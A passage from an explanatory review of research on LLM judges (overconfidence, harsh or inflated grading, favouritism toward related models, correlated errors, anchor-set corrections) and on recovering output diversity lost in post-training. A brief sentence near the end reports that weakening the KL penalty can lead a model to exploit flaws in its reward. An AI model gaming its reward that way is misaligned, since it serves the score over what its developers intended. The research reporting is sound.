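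Part of the gain in consistency is automatic, because whole-number grades often tie, and a tie conflicts with any side-by-side verdict that names a winner. Breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. Accuracy improved much less than consistency did. Depending on the judge and the scale, the expected score was closer than the ordinary grade to a human-checked score in 45% to 57% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

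The same idea works for side-by-side verdicts. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so researchers commonly ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better and B 20% when A comes first, but A 45% and B 50% when B comes first. The usual rule records a tie, but adding the probabilities gives A 1.15 and B 0.70, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, adding the probabilities cut the share of four-answer sets with contradictory rankings from 7.2% to 1.9%, while exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

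Expected scores help less when post-training has concentrated the judge's distribution. If the judge gives both answers a 4 with 99% probability, and the last 1% goes to 5 for A and to 3 for B, the expected scores are 4.01 and 3.99. Writing an explanation before the grade has a similar effect, because the explanation often largely determines the grade, as with the date "1932" in the bridge example. Sampling several explanations and averaging their expected scores would recover some of the lost uncertainty, but would take more compute.

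### How sure are judges, and how often are they right?

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 350 pairs of answers from the benchmark JudgeBench. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong, so the test measures accuracy rather than agreement with people's preferences. The researchers measured each judge's confidence in two ways. They asked the judge to state it as a percentage, and they separately drew ten verdicts at temperature 0.7 and calculated the share that agreed with the majority.

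| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy, majority of ten | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 85.4% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 78.9% | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 64.3% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 63.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 49.7% | 0.47 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average agreement was its accuracy plus its ECE, or nearly 99%. Its ten verdicts were almost always the same even though more than a third of its majority verdicts were wrong, so asking it ten times did not show which verdicts were likely to be wrong. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts varied more, and its majority verdicts were right more often than its single verdicts.

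The exact figures may be unreliable. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and Tian and colleagues do not explain the low score. If they counted unusable replies as wrong, for example, the calibration errors would overstate how overconfident the judges were. Two of the paper's tables also attribute the same results to different models.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the study, seven open models decided whether students' science answers met a given criterion. The models' stated confidence had the lowest average calibration error (0.166), followed by agreement among five samples (0.229) and token probability (0.235).

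Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three measures, but it was still overconfident. When the researchers pooled it with token probability, 86% of the values were above 0.8, although the models' accuracy was only about 70% to 78%. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases. In Tian and colleagues' test, stated confidence was also better calibrated than agreement for Claude and both GPT models, so the two studies mostly support each other. Stated confidence was only a weak guide to which grades were wrong, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64. It still did better than agreement in five of six comparisons, but the larger models' token probabilities did slightly better on two of the three datasets.

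Judges can also be too generous. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) how relevant passages were to search queries. Human assessors had already labelled the passages from 0 to 3. The models gave 45% to 67% of the passages a higher label than people had, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. Their confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. On one collection, Gemma's average confidence was 98.7% when it correctly accepted a passage and 98.9% when it wrongly accepted one.

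This kind of inflation makes good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose one search engine returns eight relevant passages out of ten and another returns four. If the judge marks every relevant passage and 40% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, it will count 8.8 and 6.4 on average, which shrinks the gap from 4 to 2.4.

The models' labels also depended on features other than relevance. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its label. Similarly, attaching a high confidence score to an answer changed the reward that reward models gave it.

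### The essay audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated judges like human examiners, whom testing agencies routinely check for harshness and consistency. He fixed his hypotheses before collecting data, then had 12 models from four providers score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Five of the judges show the main result for the Brazilian essays:

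| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error (RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge scored essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Correlation does not measure this difference, because subtracting 200 points from every one of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. The judge with the highest correlation, Opus 4.6, has a larger typical error than most of the others.

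The Brazilian reference scores come from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave it. This makes them a weak basis for deciding whether a judge is too harsh, but they don't affect the 219-point gap between judges. Two trained raters scored each English essay. Those raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. The range for eleven judges would be wider than for two people anyway, but the standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

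New versions of a model graded differently from old ones. The average score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest of the five shifts, from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was 19 points. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its pupils would appear to get much worse. Similarly, changing a benchmark's judge can make a new language model look worse than an old one. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, and Sunkavalli reports that he had predicted it would not.

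Repeating the grading made scores steadier but hardly more accurate. He split the variance of the scores into parts, which show why:

- Differences in harshness between judges, including some that depend on the essay topic, account for 4,293.
- Disagreement between judges about particular essays accounts for 3,471.
- Random variation when the same judge scores the same essay again accounts for 1,877.

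Averaging $k$ scores from one judge divides only the last part by $k$, so the typical distance from what the average judge would give is

$$\sqrt{4293 + 3471 + \frac{1877}{k}}$$

This is 98 points for one score, 92 for the average of three, and 88 for the average of an unlimited number. Even after three repetitions, the best judge's error on the English essays was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of four sets.

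Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't always correct a judge's scores. On two of the English sets, all the judges scored weak essays relatively generously and strong essays relatively harshly. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

### Where people disagree

Requests for a joke or a motto usually don't come with a rubric, and people often disagree about the results. Jiang and colleagues' Hivemind study is better known for its similarity measurements, but they also collected human ratings to test model judges on such requests. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Most datasets have only a few ratings or comparisons per item.

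The researchers then correlated the average human ratings with scores from four judges, six reward models and the perplexities of 56 language models (perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model). The correlations were clearly lower for answers of similar quality and for answers on which people disagreed. The paper describes the models as less well calibrated on these answers, although a correlation measures ranking rather than calibration.

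Some of this decline would occur even if the judges graded every kind of answer equally well. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range of human ratings, while the judge's errors stay the same size. If the correlation is 0.6 overall and the selection halves the standard deviation of the human ratings, the correlation falls to 0.35. Selecting answers that people disagree about also narrows the range of average ratings. When 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, so the most disputed answers all have averages near the middle.

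The most disputed subsets of rated answers are also small, containing 15 to 120 of the 750 answers. A correlation of 0.4 measured on 15 answers is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76. The pairwise comparisons are stronger evidence because their subsets contain at least 300 of the 500 pairs.

Even if the judges are no worse on these answers, the result matters for training. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally. Reward training with a weak penalty can turn a score difference of 0.1 into odds of thousands to one in favor of the higher-scoring answer, so a reward model's errors among equally good answers may determine which ones the trained model still produces.

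### When the judge resembles the model it grades

Models often share training history with their judges. A GPT model judging Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, would be grading a model trained partly to imitate GPT models and to produce outputs they rate highly.

Wataoka and colleagues' finding that judges prefer text they can easily predict suggests how this could raise a grade. Let $J$ be the judge's own distribution over answers to a prompt and $M$ the distribution of the model it grades. If the judge had written the answers itself, their average surprise under $J$ would be the entropy $H(J)$. For answers from $M$, it is

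$$H(M) + D(M \,\|\, J)$$

If the judge and another model have equal output entropy, the judge assigns its own answers a higher log-probability than the other model's, on average, by exactly the other model's KL divergence from the judge. A judge that gives higher grades to predictable text will therefore grade its own answers higher. A model trained on the judge's outputs diverges little from it, so its answers receive most of the same advantage.

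Mode collapse can increase this advantage. Suppose the judge is the narrowed model from the dog-name example, which gives its most common name 85% of the time. Its own answers have an average surprise of 0.85 bits, which is its entropy. If another model always gives that most common name, each of its answers has a surprise of 0.23 bits to the judge. A judge that rewards predictability would therefore score the collapsed model's answers higher, on average, than its own.

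Evidence that judges favour text from their own model family is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite work by Balog and colleagues that found no general bias towards machine-written text, even when the judge and the writer came from the same family. This fits with Wataoka and colleagues' result if judges respond to how predictable a text is rather than to who wrote it. A judge would then favour models from its own family on some tasks but not on others.

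A judge model may grade a related model higher out of favouritism or because that model is better. Measuring the favouritism therefore requires comparing the gap between the judge's scores for two models with the gap between human scores for the same models. If a judge gives a model from its own family 8.0 and a rival 7.0, while people give them 7.5 and 7.2, the judge's gap is 1.0 and the human gap is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 points of favouritism.

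*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used GPT-5.4-mini both as the main judge and as one of the 12 systems being graded. On 581 published exam cases, GPT-5.4-mini gave itself 49.7 points out of 100, well below the 61.8 it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro. This rules out extreme favouritism, but the model could still have inflated its own score by a few points.

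A judge model can share factual errors with the model it grades, which is a separate problem from sharing its style. If both learned from the same source that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1933, the judge will mark the wrong date as correct and may mark down a rival model that answers 1933. The risk is highest when the judge has no reference answer.

### Why agreement among judges overstates the evidence

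Suppose five judges compare two models that are equally likely to be better. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and all five choose model A. If their errors are independent, each verdict multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3. Five verdicts multiply them by $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69, so the probability that A is better is 98.6%.

Now suppose that in half of all comparisons the judges react to the same feature of the text and all give the same verdict, which is still right 70% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently. The odds after five votes for A are then

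$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7^5}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^5} \approx 2.9$$

The probability that A is better is now only 74%, barely more than the 70% that one judge would have given. Unanimous verdicts also rise from 17% of comparisons to 59%, so someone who looked only at how often the judges agree would conclude that they had become more reliable. If the judges always agreed, all five verdicts together would carry 0.119 bits of information about which model is better, the same as one verdict.

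In the essay audit, all eleven judges scored the English essays lower on average than the trained raters did, on all four sets. Their combined average was too low by about 19% of the scale, so adding more judges of this kind would not have corrected the error. Shared training is one possible reason, but the judges also received the same instructions, and when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably. Closely related models don't always give similar grades, as two successive versions of Claude Sonnet differed by 133 points.

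### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy for a judge's harshness is to correct its scores using an anchor set, which is a set of answers that people have also graded. One calculates how far the judge's scores fall below the human scores on the anchors, on average, and adds that amount to all its other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays after the registered part of his study. The judges' average error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

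More anchors bring little because they improve only the estimate of the offset. If the judge's error on individual essays has a standard deviation of $w$ once the true offset is gone, the average of $n$ differences adds a variance of $w^2/n$, and the total error is

$$w\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $w$ at 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160, the same as the measured errors. The remaining 159 points can still cause many wrong pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

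Anchors also show when a new version of the grader scores differently. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. When the purpose is to compare language models, the anchor set should include answers from every model in the comparison, because a single offset for all models would not correct any favouritism.

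Human grades are noisy too. Nagl and colleagues report that when 23 people graded the same 15 German law exams, the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. They therefore compared their judge's grades with three blind reviews for each of 45 solutions and found a correlation of 0.76. The rankings of the systems were also stable across six different judges. On solutions written by people, two judges passed a statistical test of whether they could replace a single human reviewer. This is good evidence for using them to grade students, but the test could not detect favouritism towards related models because it included no solutions written by models.

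Using several different judges helps more than asking one judge repeatedly. With the variances from the essay audit, averaging one score from each of three judges gives a typical error of $\sqrt{9641/3}$, or 57 points, relative to the average judge, compared with 88 for averaging unlimited scores from one judge. But the 12 judges' average was nearly 90 points below the human scores, and a larger panel would not reduce that difference.

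A panel's accuracy also depends on how its verdicts are combined. When each judge gave one verdict, a majority vote was right on 80.0% of JudgeBench pairs, slightly better than the best single judge. Tian and colleagues also had another model make the final decision, using the judges' verdicts and explanations. Qwen3-235B raised accuracy to 86.3% in this role, overruling the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, which lowered accuracy to 49.7%, the same as GPT-4o alone.

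The last option is to let judges abstain and send the doubtful cases to people. Abstaining when the verdict changes with the order of the two answers works reasonably well. In Yu and colleagues' tests, verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right 85% to 93% of the time, but this meant abstaining on roughly 30% to 45% of the pairs. (The paper reports 24% at the low end, but that model's figures add up to 100% only if the share is 30%.) Low confidence would have been a poor signal for when to abstain, since the judge was more than 95% confident in both orders in about three quarters of the contradictory cases.

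Abstention based on confidence saved little work in automated grading. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated what share of grades a school could accept unchecked if at most 10% of those grades were allowed to be wrong. With stated confidence, the share ranged from 0.5% to 31%, depending on the dataset and model size. With agreement among five samples, it never exceeded 0.4%. All five samples agreed on nearly every grade, but too many of those grades were wrong, and no threshold could be stricter than full agreement.

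Abstention can't catch a mistake that a judge makes every time with full confidence. To estimate how common such mistakes are, people need to check a random sample of the grades that the system accepted. If they find 5 errors in 100, the error rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

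## Can the lost variety be recovered?

Some of the lost variety can be recovered, because post-training often leaves good alternatives in a model but makes them too rare for users to see. Changing the sampling settings brings back few of these alternatives, changing the prompt brings back more, and changing the training has brought back the most so far.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. The model can still name Paris when a question calls for it, so other cities are still available but rare under this prompt. The same reasoning applies to less obvious cases. If changing the prompt raises an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the model could produce that answer all along. Failing to recover an answer this way is weaker evidence that the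 model has lost it, because another prompt might have worked.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature helps only if good alternatives rank clearly above nonsense. To check whether they do, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took many possible next tokens in a story, had the model complete the text after each, and used a judge model to assess whether the result made sense. Good tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. Any rule that keeps only the top of the ranking must discard good tokens or let in bad ones.

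They then used the judge's labels to keep only good tokens for the first two steps of an answer. The mean embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens) and 0.25 for both top-p and no filtering. They ran each standard rule at its most diverse setting that still gave at least 80% valid output. The reported spreads (0.11 to 0.15) are as large as most of these gaps, so the figures are only suggestive.

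The problem would remain even if a model ranked every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose a model is asked for a random digit, its ten most likely tokens are the ten digits, and each token is 0.63 times as likely as the one above it. About 99% of its outputs are then digits, but the effective number of digits is only 5.6. If it writes a three-digit number this way, 97% of outputs are valid and the effective number is 178 out of 1,000. Doubling the temperature raises the effective number to 560 but makes 27% of outputs invalid.

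Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such losses multiply. Let $m$ be the number of steps at which more than one token is valid, and $\epsilon$ the share of invalid answers one is willing to accept. If token probabilities fall off geometrically, as in the example, then

$$\frac{\text{effective number of valid answers}}{\text{number of valid answers}} \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$ as $\epsilon$ approaches 0. With almost no tolerance for invalid output, diversity at least halves at every such step.

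Another of their tests shows that the alternatives can still be present in the model's token ranking. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state and used a sampling rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. At a suitable temperature, this rule produced every state about equally often and nothing else. The valid tokens all ranked above the invalid ones, but ordinary sampling rules cut off the ranking in the wrong place. The rule did less well on random numbers because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

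### What the min-p result shows

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues set the fraction to one tenth and the temperature to 2. Similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases, compared with 79% at their standard settings, so min-p seems to have helped a little.

The earlier example, with a template token at 99%, shows why this setting might fail. Each of the ten sensible alternatives is a thousandth as likely as the template. If the software applies the temperature before min-p, a temperature of 2 raises that ratio to about 0.03, which is still below the min-p cutoff of one tenth, so min-p discards all ten. At a temperature of 3, the ratio reaches one tenth, and the alternatives would make up half of the draws, with no nonsense. The alternatives may therefore be recoverable even when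 one setting fails, although in real models bad tokens would probably get in too.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the result shows only that min-p is weak. An earlier reanalysis led by Schaeffer found no advantage for min-p in quality or diversity, even in the human ratings that its inventors had collected. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a slightly better result for min-p, with an embedding distance of 0.29 against 0.25 for no filtering. Either way, the failure of one sampling rule is little evidence about prompts. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that more general solutions were needed at the training level, but their revised paper describes decoding and training as parts of a broader approach.

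### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that a collapsed model has a different most likely output for each kind of prompt. A request for one joke produces the most likely joke, while a request for five produces the most likely list, which can contain five different jokes. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. The prompt can also ask for unlikely answers, for example only those with a probability below 0.10. The method needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

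On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of a direct request. Tests on Tulu 3, an open model with published training stages, show that much of the variety was still in the model after training. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4%. The preference-trained model's poems had a diversity of 10.8% with a direct request (24% of the base level) and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling (67%).

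When a model writes a list, it can avoid repeating earlier items, which it cannot do across separate requests. A varied list therefore shows that the model can produce alternatives, but not how often it would give each one. For this reason, the two-thirds figure does not mean that two thirds of the base model's distribution was recovered.

The list may also matter more than the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

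| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers, asking for all of them gave 92.8% coverage. Also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt gave 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

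Accuracy stayed high in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 right answers. Nearly all answers were correct with every method, and Verbalized Sampling covered more of the possible answers. These questions are so easy that only a serious loss of accuracy would show, but the researchers also report no loss on tests of commonsense reasoning and safety. In creative writing, the standard version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models. A version in which the model reasons before answering avoided this loss and improved quality in larger models.

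They also tested whether the added variety was useful. They had two models write 1,000 competition maths problems with each prompting method and another model solve them, then fine-tuned smaller models on the problems and solutions. Fine-tuning on problems from direct requests lowered average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%.

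### Are the stated probabilities calibrated?

A model might state a probability of 0.15 for a joke, but its probability of writing that exact text is usually far smaller. The stated probabilities also don't have to add up to 1. For example, if five responses must each have a probability below 0.10, the total is less than 0.50.

The best evidence for the stated probabilities comes from the question about US states. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 stated over ten trials and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was 0.12, about the same as between a fair coin and a forecast that gives heads a 70% chance. Direct requests, however, repeatedly produced states like California and Texas.

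A good match on one question does not establish calibration. Averaging ten trials can hide large errors in each list, and RedPajama only approximates Claude's training text. The stated probabilities also don't predict how the model answers when asked directly for a state. For the wider set of 40 questions, the researchers compared the pretraining text with how often the model gave each answer, not with the probabilities it stated.

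The probabilities a model states still have a practical use, because asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for less probable answers made its outputs more varied. Anyone relying on their values would first need to score them against known frequencies, such as survey results. Unlike RLCR, ordinary training does not reward a model for stating calibrated confidence.

### Rewording the request

Rewording a prompt can increase variety, even without requesting a list. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about {topic}" in advance and tested them on 12 topics with 15 models, sampling 50 answers for each combination. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

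The poet prompt raised the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the embeddings vary in, from 17 to 29 within a model and from 44 to 120 for all models together. Longer answers do not explain this, since the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers. Differences between the models' average answers grew less, and by one of the three measures they did not grow at all. Rewording the prompt therefore reduced repetition within a model more than it reduced similarity between models.

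It is less clear whether the answers contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted them by main idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers the model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Those answers might contain new ideas or just be obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality, so the experiment shows that prompts can change the diversity scores but not whether they improve the metaphors.

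### Why some researchers think prompting cannot fix collapse

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They base this on their test of Olmo 3 Think without its written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 28 percentage points on algebra and by 32 on both geometry and HumanEval. The largest gains in embedding distance, however, were only 0.046 on stories, about a seventh of what Think had lost on that task, and 0.025 on IFEval, about a sixth of the loss.

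The test shows that written reasoning did not suppress the variety. Karouzos and colleagues did not try lists or reworded prompts, so their general conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as the original argument from min-p did.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested something different from Verbalized Sampling, so both results can be right. They compared separate answers to the same ordinary prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt and let the model plan several answers together. If a million people each ask a chatbot for one joke, they will still get much the same joke unless the chatbot's software generates a hidden list of jokes and picks one at random.

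There is better evidence that prompting has limits. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on story writing. They labelled each story by attributes such as genre, location and main character's name, and computed the entropy of the labels. Brainstorming before writing, or writing several stories in one conversation, raised the entropy, but not to the base models' level.

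In their tests, larger base models gave more varied outputs, but larger instruction-tuned models gave less varied ones. Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from Verbalized Sampling can still be true, because the gain was measured against a direct request, and a model that starts with less variety has more to gain.

Heavy training can also make a model less responsive to prompts meant to restore variety. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) distinguishes a narrow default from a loss of the ability to take a requested point of view, called steerability. A model that recommends meat dishes unless the user says they are vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable.

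In one study, three models were trained towards one side of everyday value questions, such as individual freedom against the interests of the group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they increasingly chose it even when told to take the opposite side. Preference training had similar effects. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too.

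In most failures, the model could not identify which answer matched the requested view. Fine-tuning it only to recognise matching answers restored much of the lost steerability and left its default answers mostly unchanged. Permanent loss is therefore unlikely, although the labelled examples may have retaught the distinction rather than recovered it. The experiments show that prompting may stop working if training goes far enough, but they used deliberately one-sided training, so they don't measure how much steerability deployed models have lost.

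### Rewarding all good answers equally

Reward training with a KL penalty favours answers that were already common, even when rarer ones earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues designed mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) to correct this. It picks an anchor $z$, a good answer that is common under the reference model, and replaces the reward of every other good answer $y$ with

$$\tilde{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

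The rarer an answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\tilde{r}(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right side no longer depends on $y$, so all good answers become equally likely. In the earlier maths example, the target for the two correct solutions changes from 80% and 20% to 50% each. Bad answers keep their original reward.

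GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in a model that designs molecules and in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers. MARA worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty.

The formula gives equal probability to each acceptable text rather than to each idea, so a joke with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times as much total probability as a joke with only one. It also gives the best answers no more probability than answers that barely count as good, so the result depends heavily on where developers set the threshold.

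Sinha and colleagues propose a related correction that divides an answer's reward by its current probability. This makes the model's probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two jokes with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would get 55% and 45%, instead of odds of 22,000 to 1. Bad answers need a reward of almost zero, because otherwise many of them together could take up much of the probability.

### Changing the divergence

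Other methods penalise a model for dropping answers it could give before. Li et al. use samples from the initial model as a kind of rehearsal during training. They report gains in pass@1 and pass@k on maths and database queries, and less forgetting on tasks outside the model's training.

This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that changing the direction of the penalty does not make the target diverse. Rehearsal can stop a model from losing its rarer answers during training, but it doesn't push the model to make them as common as the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution from a group of sampled answers and trains the model to cover all of it, rather than to stay close to the initial model.

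Such changes can reduce quality. *SAGE* (2026) notes that weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, lowers pass@1, or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

### Variety on request

A model can be trained to vary its answers only when instructed to. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 3". The model answers the same prompt in each role, and each answer is rewarded for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. Without a role number, the model answers normally.

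The method first compares each answer's quality with that of five answers from the original model, so that strange answers don't earn this reward. The minimum quality score starts from the lowest of those five scores, so it is not high, but a separate reward encourages better answers. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages, which are two easy ways to make answers look different.

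When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original Qwen3-8B. On four open-ended benchmarks, embedding distance rose by 155.5%. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points (the abstract calls this a percentage increase), though the quality reward may explain that gain better than the variety does. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the question set of the same name, also trains models to vary their answers on request. It uses this to keep attempts more varied during reinforcement learning on maths and code.

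Dierking and colleagues instead let developers choose how often each viewpoint should appear. In theory, their method changes only those shares and leaves the best distribution of answers within each viewpoint intact. In their experiments, it improved the reward on one value question while moving the model's views on another closer to the chosen shares.

### Separating what to say from how to say it

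Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches two things at once. It teaches a model how to write a good answer, but also which subjects and plots are common in the example answers. They write the distribution of answers as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is a plan for the answer, $R$ is how often each plan occurs, and $Q$ is how the model carries it out. If most of the fine-tuning examples share one theme, ordinary fine-tuning makes that theme dominate the model's own stories too. The goal is to improve $Q$ while leaving $R$ alone.

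Their method therefore adds short notes to the pretraining documents, listing details such as the topic, the type of text and the people involved. Fine-tuning examples also have notes, but the model is trained only on the answer that follows them. It therefore learns to follow notes without learning to prefer the ones in the examples. When a user asks for a story, the model writes its own notes and then the story.

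On story writing, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Larger models and more fine-tuning examples also increased diversity, although they reduced it under ordinary fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues report that the method balances diversity and quality better than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the notes must be part of pretraining, so the method cannot simply be added to an existing model. Their work also concerns supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training could still narrow the choice of plans.
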